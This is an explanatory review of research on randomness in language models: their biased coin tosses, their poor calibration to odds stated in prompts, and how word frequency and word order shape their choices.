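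Van Koevering and Kleinberg's human benchmark is an error of 0.2439, the best result from Kleinberg and colleagues. It came from a lookup table of all possible strings, which can capture patterns that a regression misses. The comparable figure is 0.2475, which Kleinberg and colleagues obtained with LASSO and which is equivalent to guessing right about 55% of the time. Against that figure, most models look even less human, but Llama 3.1 looks about as unpredictable as people.

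The human error also comes from one regression fitted to all 471 people. If one person alternates too much and another too little, their habits partly cancel out, and each may be much easier to predict alone. Falk and Konold report that a minority of people alternate less than a fair coin. A fairer test would fit a separate regression to each person, as Van Koevering and Kleinberg did for each model.

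### Why a higher temperature does not cure the pattern

As with single tosses, a higher temperature weakens the bias of each toss in a list but doesn't remove it. A model that switches between heads and tails 80% of the time at temperature 1 still does so 72% of the time at 1.5. Each toss still depends on the one before it, unlike the tosses of a real coin.

In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) had openly available models write random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and recorded both words' probabilities at every step. For most word pairs, one word was at least twice as likely as the other at more than 75% of the steps, which limited the influence of the random draw on the sequence. At a temperature of 1.5, a model would still choose a word that is exactly twice as likely as the other 61% of the time.

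The sequences looked more random when the two outcomes were called 0 and 1. These sequences passed 74% of a standard set of randomness tests on average, against 46% for other pairs of labels. Richardeau and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen many strings of zeros and ones in training.

Llama 3 is the extreme case, with 97% of its 655 usable lists beginning heads, tails, heads, heads. A fair coin produces that opening 6% of the time. At temperature 1.5, 40 of 49 lists still began that way. Van Koevering and Kleinberg measured a small version of the model at temperature 1 and found that the uncertainty in its first two tosses was zero to three decimal places. With odds this lopsided, raising the temperature changes the tosses very little before it makes the rest of the text unreadable.

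### When a run turns into a pattern

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) had already compared models' tosses with human ones in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*. They asked models for 1,000 tosses of a weighted coin, stated its odds and supplied the first toss. They collected 200 continuations per model for each of 13 odds and kept up to 50 tosses from each continuation. The main model was text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

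Its share of tails roughly followed the stated odds, but the share varied too little from list to list, and long runs were too rare. GPT-4's lists varied even less. Bigelow and colleagues could reproduce part of this with a simple rule based on the memory theory of human errors. If *p* is the stated probability of tails and *m* is the share of tails among the last five tosses, the rule gives the next toss a probability of tails of

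$$P(\text{tails}) = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ 2p - m)\bigr)$$

One rule bases the chance of each toss on the previous five. For a fair coin, four tails in those five reduce the chance of another to 20%, and five tails reduce it to zero. This rule matched GPT-3.5's tosses better than independent tosses did, but GPT-3.5 also repeated stretches of up to 20 tosses more often than the rule predicts.

The stated odds affected the models in one way that was very unlike human behavior. At exactly 50%, the models mostly alternated heads and tails throughout, but at 49% or 51% their lists became irregular.

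In their best-known experiment, Bigelow and colleagues prompted models with different lengths of a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. They added up the probabilities of all continuations that fitted the pattern. Only three of the 64 possible six-toss continuations fit. With a short prompt, GPT-3.5's continuations looked random. As the prompt grew, one version switched sharply to repeating the pattern almost without error. GPT-3.5's answers changed just as sharply when the task was to say whether a sequence came from a random process or a non-random algorithm.

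Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as the model selecting among several hypotheses about the sequence, including "random coin" and "repeating pattern". On their account, the text so far determines which hypothesis controls the next toss. If the model instead averaged the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability, they would expect a gradual change.

The sharp switch is weaker evidence for selection than it appears, because averaging can also produce an abrupt change, depending on how quickly the evidence accumulates. An ideal reasoner who averages might initially consider a random coin 1,000 times as probable as a particular repeating pattern. Each toss that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour, because that toss is certain under the pattern and has a probability of one half under the coin. After seven such tosses the pattern has a probability of 11%, and after 13 it has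 89%. The experiment does show that a model's "random" tosses depend heavily on the tosses already in the text.

The same sensitivity may explain one way some models differ completely from people. Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave models short histories of tosses and measured the probability that the next word would be heads.

| Tosses so far | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
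| Heads | 37% | 0.1% | 49% | 62% | 55% |
| Four heads | 57% | 0.1% | 74% | 74% | 27% |
| Tails | 61% | 99.6% | 45% | 51% | 57% |
| Four tails | 53% | 100% | 55% | 47% | 21% |

After three heads, the online workers wrote another heads 48% of the time, compared with only 30% for people in an older experiment. GPT-4 also tends to end runs, but with near certainty. In contrast, both Llama models are likely to continue a run of four heads, and Gemma is likely to continue a run of four tails. A model would behave this way if it treated four identical tosses as the start of a pattern. These models rarely write such runs themselves, so the difference is easy to miss in the lists they produce.

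### How far the likeness goes

The models' tosses resemble people's, at least in the direction of their errors. Most of the models start with heads too often, switch between heads and tails too often and keep the two totals too even. The obvious explanation is that they have learned people's idea of what randomness looks like. They can't simply be copying tosses that people wrote down, because Van Koevering and Kleinberg found hardly any such lists in samples of the kind of text used for training.

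The causes of human bias don't apply as easily to language models. A person may avoid long runs because of a short memory, but a model has all the earlier tosses available when it computes the next one. If models share a human bias, they probably learned it from text, without having the human limitations that caused it.

Human influence also cannot explain why the models differ so much. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 come from the same company and divide text into tokens in the same way, yet only Llama 3 has the fixed opening. Richardeau and colleagues used such differences to identify models. They tested 237 configurations of 25 models, where a configuration includes settings such as the temperature and the standing instructions that precede a user's request. From 32 sequences, their software identified the right configuration 77% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a blind guess.

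People have individual styles too, so variety alone doesn't make the models' tosses unlike human ones. But a person's style would hardly change completely between a 50% coin and a 51% coin, and it wouldn't depend on whether there were spaces between the letters. The small Llama 3's alternation rate fell from 0.65 to 0.38 when it had to write its tosses without spaces. Human bias may explain why models tend to err in the same direction as people, but the size of the error depends on the model and prompt.

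Van Koevering and Kleinberg warn that using models in place of human participants could mislead researchers about human judgement. A model that matches people on one measure may still differ from them on another. At temperature 1, Llama 3.1 started 81% of its lists with heads, almost exactly the usual human figure, but when asked to toss a single fair coin, it gave heads every time.

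## Do a model's word probabilities match the odds stated in the text?

Suppose a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and Tommy takes one without looking. The chance of red is 99 in 197, just over 50%. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o this scenario in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) and found that it assigned a probability of 99.7% to "red" as the next word.

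In these problems the text gives the odds, whereas a model asked to toss a coin must supply them from general knowledge. The odds also change from one problem to the next, so a fixed habit such as favouring "heads" cannot produce the right answers. Lovering and colleagues call a model calibrated if its probabilities for the possible outcomes are in the same proportion as the odds that the text states or implies. This differs from the more familiar sense of calibration, in which a forecaster who is 80% sure should be right 80% of the time.

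### The problems and the models

Lovering and colleagues generated about 203,000 problems from templates. Most of them, 165,000, are colour problems that combine every ordered pair of 11 colours with 300 pairs of numbers between 1 and 999, in five settings such as marbles in a bag or shirts in a pile. Another 33,600 are word problems with more varied outcomes. In one, a grove has 17 spruces and 99 cedars of about the same height, and lightning strikes a tree. The remaining 4,500 are range problems, which ask for a number drawn uniformly from a short interval, such as from 2 up to but not including 5. These problems have about five equally likely answers on average.

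The study covers 12 tuned models from 2023 and 2024. Four are OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The other eight are openly available models from Meta, Google, Mistral and 01.AI, the Chinese company that makes the Yi models. The researchers also tested the base versions of these eight.

A base model continued the sentence without any instruction. A tuned model first received an instruction, which in one version described it as "a perfectly calibrated language model" whose probabilities should correspond to the values in the text. The prompt also contained a made-up reply in which the model agreed. A tuned model therefore had no good reason to read the task as naming the most likely colour.

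A model can spread one answer over several spellings, so Lovering and colleagues added up the probabilities of "red", "Red" and the same words with a space in front. They did not count longer continuations such as "a deep red". This omission matters little for most tuned models but a good deal for base models.

### Three scores, worked through for one bag

The simplest score is probability mass, the total probability the model gives to the valid outcomes. If a model puts 30% on red and blue together and 70% on other words, its split between the two colours applies only to the 30% of cases where it would write one of them.

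The main score measures the distance from the right odds. The paper calls it the Wasserstein distance, like the sand-heap measure that Zhao and colleagues used, but for a single problem it reduces to something more familiar. The researchers computed it with a function from SciPy, a Python library, which finds the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another. Each problem supplies just one point per side, the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, so the cost is the straight-line distance between them:

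$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (\pi_i - p_i)^2}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the model's probability for outcome *i* and $p_i$ is the ideal one. With two outcomes and no probability on other words, the distance is √2 times the error in either probability, so a score of 0.40 means each probability is off by 28 percentage points.

The last score, which the paper calls relative entropy, is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus that of the ideal ones. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and rises as the probabilities become more even, so the score is negative if the model's probabilities are too concentrated and positive if they are too even.

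For a bag with 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of another, the ideal probabilities are 51/149 and 98/149, or about 0.34 and 0.66.

| Rule | Colour listed first (51) | Colour listed second (98) | Distance | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% on the larger number | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Always the larger number | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | −0.93 |
| Always the first colour | 1 | 0 | 0.93 | −0.93 |
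| Neither colour | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | none |

Always picking the larger number is wrong by 0.34 in each probability, a distance of 0.34 × √2 = 0.48. Always picking the first colour is wrong by 0.66 in each, a distance of 0.93. Both rules are equally overconfident, so only the distance distinguishes them. The distance also penalises a model for putting probability on other words, so it is 0.74 when neither colour gets any probability.

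Lovering and colleagues tested this bag with purple listed before white, and then with the two colour names swapped. The table gives the probability of purple in each case.

| Model | 51 purple, 98 white | 51 white, 98 purple |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 34% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1% | 100% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100% | 90% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured the colour with the larger number, and Yi favoured the colour mentioned first. Llama and Mixtral favoured purple both times, regardless of its number or position. These results come from single prompts, but they illustrate how a model can respond to a feature of the sentence unrelated to the odds.

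GPT-4o came closest when purple was listed first, giving white 75.5% instead of 66%. It had been almost certain of red when red outnumbered blue by a single marble, so it was much more confident with a small majority than with one of nearly two to one.

### Twelve models against a rule of thumb

The next table gives the average distance for each tuned model, with four simple rules for comparison. Lower is better.

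| Model or rule | Colour problems | Word problems | Range problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *70% on the larger number* | 0.15 | 0.17 | n/a |
| *Random, fairly even split* | 0.27 | 0.29 | see below |
| *Always the larger number* | 0.47 | 0.44 | n/a |
| *Always the first option* | 0.71 | 0.71 | see below |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
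| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

No model beat the rule that gives 70% probability to the larger number. On colour problems, six models beat the cruder rule of always picking the larger number, but no model did on word problems.

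The 70% rule has an advantage on these problems because its fixed answer is close to the average correct one. Always picking the larger number is wrong by exactly the probability of the less likely colour. That strategy's score of 0.47 therefore implies that the less likely colour had an average probability of about 33%, and the likelier colour about 67%.

But even a rule without that advantage would have beaten all 12 models on both sets. A model that ignored the numbers and always split its probability evenly between the two colours would be off by 17 points on average, a distance of 0.24. On word problems, its distance would be about 0.27. Almost all of the 12 models' error comes from confidence that the numbers don't justify.

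The GPT models' scores on word problems are harder to interpret, because these models often gave a lot of probability to words outside the two options. GPT-4 Turbo gave the two options only about half of its probability. In the 51-to-98 case, a model that divided that half in exact proportion to the odds would still score 0.37. The word-problem scores therefore reflect both the probability given to other words and a poor split between the two options. On colour problems, the GPT models gave close to 100% of their probability to the options, so those scores reflect the split.

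For range problems, the published scores for the simple rules don't fit the definition. Always naming one of five equally likely numbers gives a distance of 0.89, but the paper lists 0.38. The models' scores do fit the definition. They are all below 0.89, but most of the models are still far from an even spread.

The templates do not seem to be the problem. Lovering and colleagues had GPT-4o write 500 new templates and 500 introductions to put before the colour problems, then retested three of the open models. The introductions made no significant difference, and Llama 3.1 and Yi-1.5-9B did slightly worse with the new templates.

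Most models occasionally got the odds right. The researchers counted a problem as solved if the distance between the model's probabilities and the stated odds was below 0.05, which for two outcomes means an error of at most 3.5 percentage points. These models can therefore produce graded probabilities in this format, but only for particular combinations of numbers and colours.

### More valid answers, less spread among them

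Tuning made the models much more likely to give the right kind of answer. On colour problems, the base models put 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, and the tuned models put 54% to nearly 100% on them.

Tuning also concentrated the probability on fewer options. Among the eight models with both base and tuned versions, entropy fell by an average of 0.50 bits on colour problems, 0.36 on word problems and 1.19 on range problems, leaving the tuned models at 42% to 55% of the ideal entropy. On range problems, the most likely number had an average probability of 28% in the base models and 66% in the tuned ones, when it should have had 23%. It was the same number before and after tuning in 48% of cases, so tuning often strengthened a preference the base model already had.

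The base models' entropy on colour problems was close to ideal, but this doesn't show that they had the right odds. An ideal model averages nearly 0.9 bits on these problems, and an even split has 1 bit, so a base model could get a similar figure by splitting its probability about evenly between the two colours regardless of the numbers. The distance score doesn't show whether the odds were right either, because it also reflects the large share of probability on other words. Llama 3.1's base version scored 0.55, but it put only 38% of its probability on the two colours. Even if it had divided that 38% in exactly the right ratio, it would have scored 0.46 in the 51-to-98 case.

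Range problems allow a cleaner comparison, because the base models put 82% to 96% of their probability on the listed answers. All eight base models came closer to the ideal than their tuned versions, with distances of 0.13 to 0.21 compared with 0.22 to 0.71. Unlike the tuned models, they had slightly more entropy than the ideal. The ideal is already an even split among the valid numbers, so the base models must have put some probability on numbers outside the interval.

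The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of tuning, because only the tuned models received the instruction to be calibrated. But that instruction should have helped them, so it probably didn't cause their lower entropy.

### First, second, larger or purple

To find out what the models were responding to, Lovering and colleagues tested each ordered pair of colours with 100 pairs of numbers, in which the larger number came first about as often as second. A model is responding to the numbers if its preference moves with the larger one, and to position if it favours the first colour for all 100 pairs.

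When purple came before white, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 problems. When the order was reversed, it favoured the colour with the larger number in 99 of the 100. Changing the word order switched the model from ignoring the numbers to almost always favouring the larger one, but it was badly overconfident with both orders.

White had a similar effect in other pairs. When white came first, GPT-4o mini tended to pick the larger number, and when white came second, it tended to pick the first colour. "Pick the first colour" only describes this behaviour, and Lovering and colleagues point out that a rule such as "pick the first colour before any that starts with w" would fit the same results.

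The GPT models and Gemma 2 27B, by contrast, mostly favoured the colour with the larger number. Llama 3.1 8B often favoured the second colour, and several other open models favoured a colour based on its position or its number, depending on the colours involved. Listing white first reduced the error for most models.

For each model, Lovering and colleagues ranked the colours by their effect, then compared the rankings. They suggest that similar models have similar rankings, perhaps because of their training data. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fit this, with a correlation of 0.46, but a shared developer did not reliably predict similar rankings. The strongest correlation, 0.62, was between GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B, while the rankings for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, both from OpenAI, tended to be opposite, with a correlation of −0.61.

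### What the frequency of numbers can explain

Some numbers occur much more often than others in training text, which might distort the model's probabilities. OpenAI and the other developers don't publish their training data in full, so Lovering and colleagues counted numbers in Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. For each problem, they calculated the difference in frequency between the two numbers, then used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to test whether that difference was related to the model's error.

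On colour problems, all eight base models tended to make larger errors when the frequency gap was larger, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. Nine of the 12 tuned models had negative correlations, down to −0.61 for GPT-4o mini, although one of the nine was practically zero. The other three had positive correlations, including 0.57 for Llama 3.1. On word problems, the base models again had clearly positive correlations, while most of the tuned models showed little correlation.

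Lovering and colleagues conclude that frequency harms the calibration of base models and helps that of tuned ones. These opposite results could also arise without any effect of frequency, because the gap in frequency between two numbers is probably related to the odds they imply. Small numbers are generally more common in text, so 1 and 10 should differ more in frequency than 9 and 10 do, and 1 and 10 also imply more lopsided odds.

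| Numbers | Ideal split | Error of an even split | Error of always picking the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 47/53 | 3 points | 47 points |
| 1 and 10 | 9/91 | 41 points | 9 points |

A model that hedges does worse as the odds become more lopsided, while a model that always picks the larger number does better. The base models had high entropy, as a hedging model would, and positive correlations. The GPT models and Gemma 2 27B, which mostly picked the larger number, had correlations between −0.40 and −0.61. Llama 3.1 was an exception but also fits this pattern, since among the tuned models it had the entropy closest to the ideal on colour problems and the strongest positive correlation.

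A fairer test would hold the odds fixed and vary only how common the numbers are. For example, 20 and 40 imply the same odds as 23 and 46, but round numbers are more common. Until someone runs such a test, the correlations support the claim that errors depend on which numbers appear in the text, but don't establish whether the frequency of those numbers is the reason. Dolma also only approximates each model's training data, which adds uncertainty, though the researchers reasonably expect large collections of web text to overlap.

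Researchers who train a model from scratch know what data it learned from. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an artificial language consisting only of the numbers from zero to two million, written in words. They chose how often each number appeared and compared the model's probabilities with those frequencies. The model learned several distributions well, including a uniform one, but it gave too much probability to numbers such as "one", which often occur inside longer numbers such as "one hundred and nine". The model also failed when a number's probability depended on whether it was divisible by 3, which can't be determined from the number's last word.

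This experiment shows that patterns in training text can distort a model's probabilities in ways that simple frequency counts would miss. It doesn't explain the errors in the marble problems, because Ranga and colleagues tested whether a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, not whether it follows odds stated in a prompt.

### One word, with no time to calculate

The marble study supports only limited conclusions because each answer was a single token, which left the model no room to write out a calculation. Turning 51 and 98 into 34% and 66% takes some arithmetic, and Lovering and colleagues suggest that weak mathematical ability contributes to poor calibration. But arithmetic can't be the main obstacle for 98 and 99, because treating the numbers as roughly equal would give nearly the right probabilities.

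Jang and colleagues stated the probabilities in the prompt, so the model had no arithmetic to do. When the prompt specified 70% and 30% for two options, GPT-4o gave the likelier one in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it gave only the other option. With three options at 50%, 30% and 20%, it gave the likeliest 98% of the time. Another prompt assigned 50% each to options 1 and 5 and zero to the three options between them. GPT-4o never chose any of those three, but it never chose option 5 either. It evidently used the stated probabilities to decide which answers were acceptable and which was best, but did not choose answers in proportion to them.

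Explicit wording about chance doesn't reliably help either. *Certain but not Probable?* extended the marble study with prompts that leave the odds implicit, such as a request to roll a die, and then added words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". GPT-4.1's average probability for the card it drew fell from 40% to 13%, but the correct figure is 2%. The same change raised the DeepSeek model's average from 60% to 99%. Both models still answered "heads" with a probability of nearly 100% when the prompt specified a "fair" coin. The researchers took only five samples per prompt, so small differences mean little, but the coin result is hard to doubt.

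Nobody can read a person's next-word probabilities, so Lovering and colleagues compared people with models in a game of matching pennies. In each of 100 rounds, a player chooses heads or tails while a simple program tries to predict the choice from earlier ones. The program would be right half the time against a perfectly random player. It was right 67% of the time against ten volunteers with technical backgrounds, 67% against GPT-4 Turbo, 64% against GPT-4o and 60% against GPT-3.5. The volunteers were no less predictable than the models, but the game is little evidence of whether people would respond sensibly to 98 and 99 marbles.

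The study also assumes that next-word probabilities should match the odds in the text. This is debatable for a base model continuing a story, but less so for the tuned models, which were instructed to match those odds.

### Newer models, and models trained for the task

*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from Lovering's company, Kensho, covers models released after the original study. It reports results for 10,000 new colour problems per model. GPT-5.2 always favoured the larger number, and GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the first colour. GPT-5.1 behaved quite differently from GPT-5.2. None of the newer models had a lower average error than GPT-4o, from 2024.

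These results cover the newer models only when they answer without reasoning, because OpenAI revealed next-word probabilities for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only with reasoning switched off. For most of its other reasoning models, it did not reveal them at all. The follow-up comes from the original study's first author and uses the same kind of problem, so it is a useful update but not an independent replication.

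In an independent study, *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested 12 tuned models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt named a distribution and its parameters and asked for one number. As in the marble study, the original models' next-word probabilities were far from those of the stated distribution.

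Baldelli and colleagues then tried to improve the models with two training methods. One lists every valid answer with its target probability, calculates the correct next-token probabilities at each step, and trains the model towards them. Suppose the valid answers are 7, 10, 11 and 12, each with a probability of 25%, and every digit is a separate token. The first token should then be 1 with a probability of 75% and 7 with a probability of 25%. After a 1, the model should divide its probability equally among 0, 1 and 2. The other method trains the model on many answers drawn at random from the target distribution.

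Both methods worked about equally well. On types of distribution that were absent from the training, such as weighted coins and a six-way choice with stated probabilities, the typical error in the sampled numbers fell to between a half and a quarter of its former size. The mismatch in next-word probabilities, measured by a different score, fell to roughly a tenth. The improvement also held when the prompt was reworded. A network that predicts one token at a time can therefore learn to turn stated odds into matching probabilities, at least for answers that are numbers. However, the training made some of the models worse at arithmetic problems.

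## How far do word frequency and word order explain the bias?

People don't write "heads" and "tails" equally often, and they almost always say "heads or tails" rather than "tails or heads". Linguists call a pair with a fixed order, like this one or "salt and pepper", a frozen binomial. Language models learn such habits from the text they are trained on, and Van Koevering and Kleinberg suggest that these habits, rather than anything to do with coins, lead models to start with heads.

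The explanation claims that a model with two acceptable answers favours the word that is more common in text, and also the word that usually comes first when the two appear together. Both claims should hold for a base model and for a coin with any odds, because neither depends on how the coin behaves.

### A coin toss as a prediction about text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, use Bayes' rule to explain why the frequency of an answer should matter:

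$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The last factor is how common the output is as a piece of text, whatever the question was. In most tasks the other factor outweighs it, because only one answer fits the question. A request for a coin toss has two answers that fit. Dividing the formula for heads by the formula for tails gives

$$\frac{P(\text{heads}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{tails}\mid\text{prompt})} = \frac{P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{heads})}{P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{tails})}\times\frac{P(\text{heads})}{P(\text{tails})}$$

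If the prompt fits both words equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds equal the ratio of the two words' frequencies. Frequency would then matter most in the coin-toss task.

But the prompt doesn't fit both words equally well. "Heads" has many uses unrelated to coins, as in "heads of state" or "she heads the team". These uses make the word more common, but they also reduce the share of its uses that are about coins. Suppose a collection of text contains "heads" 1,000 times and "tails" 200 times, and that 120 of the uses of "heads" and 80 of the uses of "tails" follow a mention of a coin toss. "Heads" is five times as common overall, but only 12% of its uses follow such a mention, compared with 40% for "tails". Multiplying 5 by 0.12/0.40 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so a perfect predictor would give heads 60%, which matches the 120 out of 200 uses that follow a coin toss. The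 other 880 uses of "heads" would influence the answer only if the predictor were imperfect.

The explanation has a careful version, based on what people write after mentioning a toss, and a cruder one, based on how common the word "heads" is overall. If either is right, base models should already favour heads, and the bias should change with the wording and language of the prompt. French speakers, for example, say "pile ou face", which puts tails first.

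### Frequency in tasks that have nothing to do with chance

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3. They chose 11 tasks in which the probability of the answer should not matter. One was to decode messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its mistakes tended to turn unlikely sentences into likely ones. For example, it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted" when the correct answer was that people's names "were chanted for security reasons".

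The models also counted the words in a list, and they were often most accurate when the answer was a multiple of 10, the most common kind of number in text. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in text than with how large the number is (0.84 versus 0.70 in absolute value). If common text can displace a right answer that the model could have worked out, it should influence a toss even more, because a toss has no right answer. However, all five systems were tuned models, and McCoy and colleagues did not analyze the effects of tuning.

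Frequency also affects the probability a model assigns to a description of an event. In *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues compared pairs of sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They tested five models trained only to predict text, from BERT (2018) to MPT, which they added after its release in 2023. The models gave the more likely event the higher probability in 74% to 84% of these pairs, compared with 95% for human ratings. When the reversed event was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", the models gave the possible event the higher probability in 93% to 98% of pairs.

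The models had evidently learned a lot about events, but the probability they gave a sentence depended heavily on the words in it. Across the models, the correlation between a sentence's score and the score of its reversed version ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, so a sentence that scored well usually still scored well after being reversed, even when it no longer made sense. Human plausibility ratings showed no such positive correlation. Longer sentences scored lower in all five models, and more common words raised the score in most of them. A model can likewise give "heads" a higher probability than "tails" without representing the coin as unfair.

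Text also misrepresents the world because people rarely state the obvious, which researchers call reporting bias. Writers usually call a yellow banana just "a banana", but they are more likely to mention the colour of a green one. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that, in large collections of text, writers mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects with several. Kauf and colleagues think reporting bias partly explains why models have difficulty distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

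Reporting bias in this sense doesn't predict heads, because neither side of a coin is more remarkable than the other. But textbook authors and novelists make up many of the tosses in text, and most people who make up tosses start with heads. This may contribute to the bias, because a model that copied the text perfectly would copy that preference too.

### What base models do

The best evidence for the explanation comes from base models. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* gave models 50 sentence openings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of the two sides. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and OLMoE, in base and tuned versions. All of them favoured heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, the base models mostly ignored it and kept the probability of heads between 60%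 and 80%.

Size made little difference in the Pythia family of base models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. This fits the explanation well, because the Pythia models all learned from the same text and so should have picked up the same tendencies.

The evidence that "heads" is the more common word is less direct. Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually give a frequent word its own token and split rarer ones. "Tails" takes two tokens in some of the vocabularies, and the study interprets this as a sign that it appears less often in training text. But a tokeniser counts every use of a word, including "heads of state", so this supports only the cruder claim that "heads" is more common overall, not that it is more common in coin tosses. Counting which word follows phrases such as "the coin landed on" would be a better test. Anyone could do this for OLMoE,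 because its developers published the training text.

Ranga and colleagues provide evidence that a word's other uses can affect the probability a model gives it as a complete number. Their small model, trained on the numbers up to two million written in words, gave too much probability to numbers that often occur inside longer ones, and "one" had the largest excess. In this artificial language, 1,101,101 numbers begin with the word "one", such as "one million and six", and only one of them ends there, so the probability of stopping after an opening "one" should be less than one in a million. Elsewhere, "one" is often the last word, as in "two hundred and one". If the model applies that pattern even slightly at the beginning of a number, it will produce "one" far too often, which may explain the excess.

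Ranga and colleagues themselves draw the parallel with heads and tails. Their experiment shows that such a leak can occur, but not that it is large enough to matter for a coin. The excess was large only relative to a target of one in two million, and the model's overall distribution remained close to uniform. A leak of that absolute size would be too small to notice in a coin toss, though a model trained on ordinary text could have a larger one.

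How often a number appears in text is a poor explanation for models' favourite numbers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* attributes the popularity of 7 and 42 to their frequency in training text. But multiples of 10 are even more common, and tuned models asked for a random number from 1 to 100 almost never choose them. Frequency can explain these favourites only if it means how often people write 42 when they want an arbitrary number. That is plausible, but it explains the bias by people's idea of a random number rather than by how common the word is.

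### Named first, named last

Word order can influence a model through the customary order it learned in training and through the order in the prompt, which an experimenter can change.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, which mainly tested Gemini and Qwen3 models, asked models to choose at random from the list "left, right, up, down, fire". The favourite was "up". When the list was reordered to "up, down, left, right, fire", the favourites were "left" and "right". Word frequency can't explain this, because "up" is much more common than the other two and would have been the favourite both times. A preference for the first item can't explain it either, because the first item was never the favourite. The favourites were always third or fourth in the list, much as the correct answers in model-written exam questions cluster in the middle.

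Prompt wording affects the results even when there are only two outcomes and therefore no middle one. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) used four wordings to ask Llama 3.1 for a 0 or a 1 with given odds. A prompt that gave only the probability of a 1 produced too many 1s. Prompts that gave both probabilities were more accurate, but a clear bias remained with all four wordings.

To test the effect of word order, Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked language models for lists of 20 coin tosses at temperature 1.5. They named either heads or tails first in the prompt and recorded how many lists began with heads. The human figures come from Bar-Hillel and colleagues, and the last column is the average of the two orders.

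| | Heads named first | Tails named first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 50% | 63% |
| Llama 3 | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 | 61% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 | 79% | 94% | 86% |
| Qwen | 47% | 91% | 69% |

People lean towards the side they hear first, and so did GPT-3.5. But naming tails first increased the share of heads in four of the six models, nearly doubling it in Qwen. Several models therefore seem to have favoured the side named last, rather than simply repeating the first. The smallest differences, for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, may be due to chance. The researchers also had to discard many unusable answers at this temperature.

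The averages fit the explanation better. Averaging the two orders should largely cancel the effect of the prompt, yet every model still opened with heads between 60% and 87% of the time, close to the base models' 60% to 80%. Either a stored preference for the more common word or the stored phrase "heads or tails" would produce this.

Such a preference can change easily with the wording of the prompt. At the same temperature, Llama 3 began every list with heads when the prompt named neither side, but only half of the lists when the prompt named heads and then tails.

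### The same coin in four languages

Translating a request for a coin toss changes the words and their usual order but leaves the odds the same. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven tuned models for a toss in English, Chinese, French and Spanish, 50 times each at temperature 1 and without reasoning. The table gives the more frequent side's share of the tosses.

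| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
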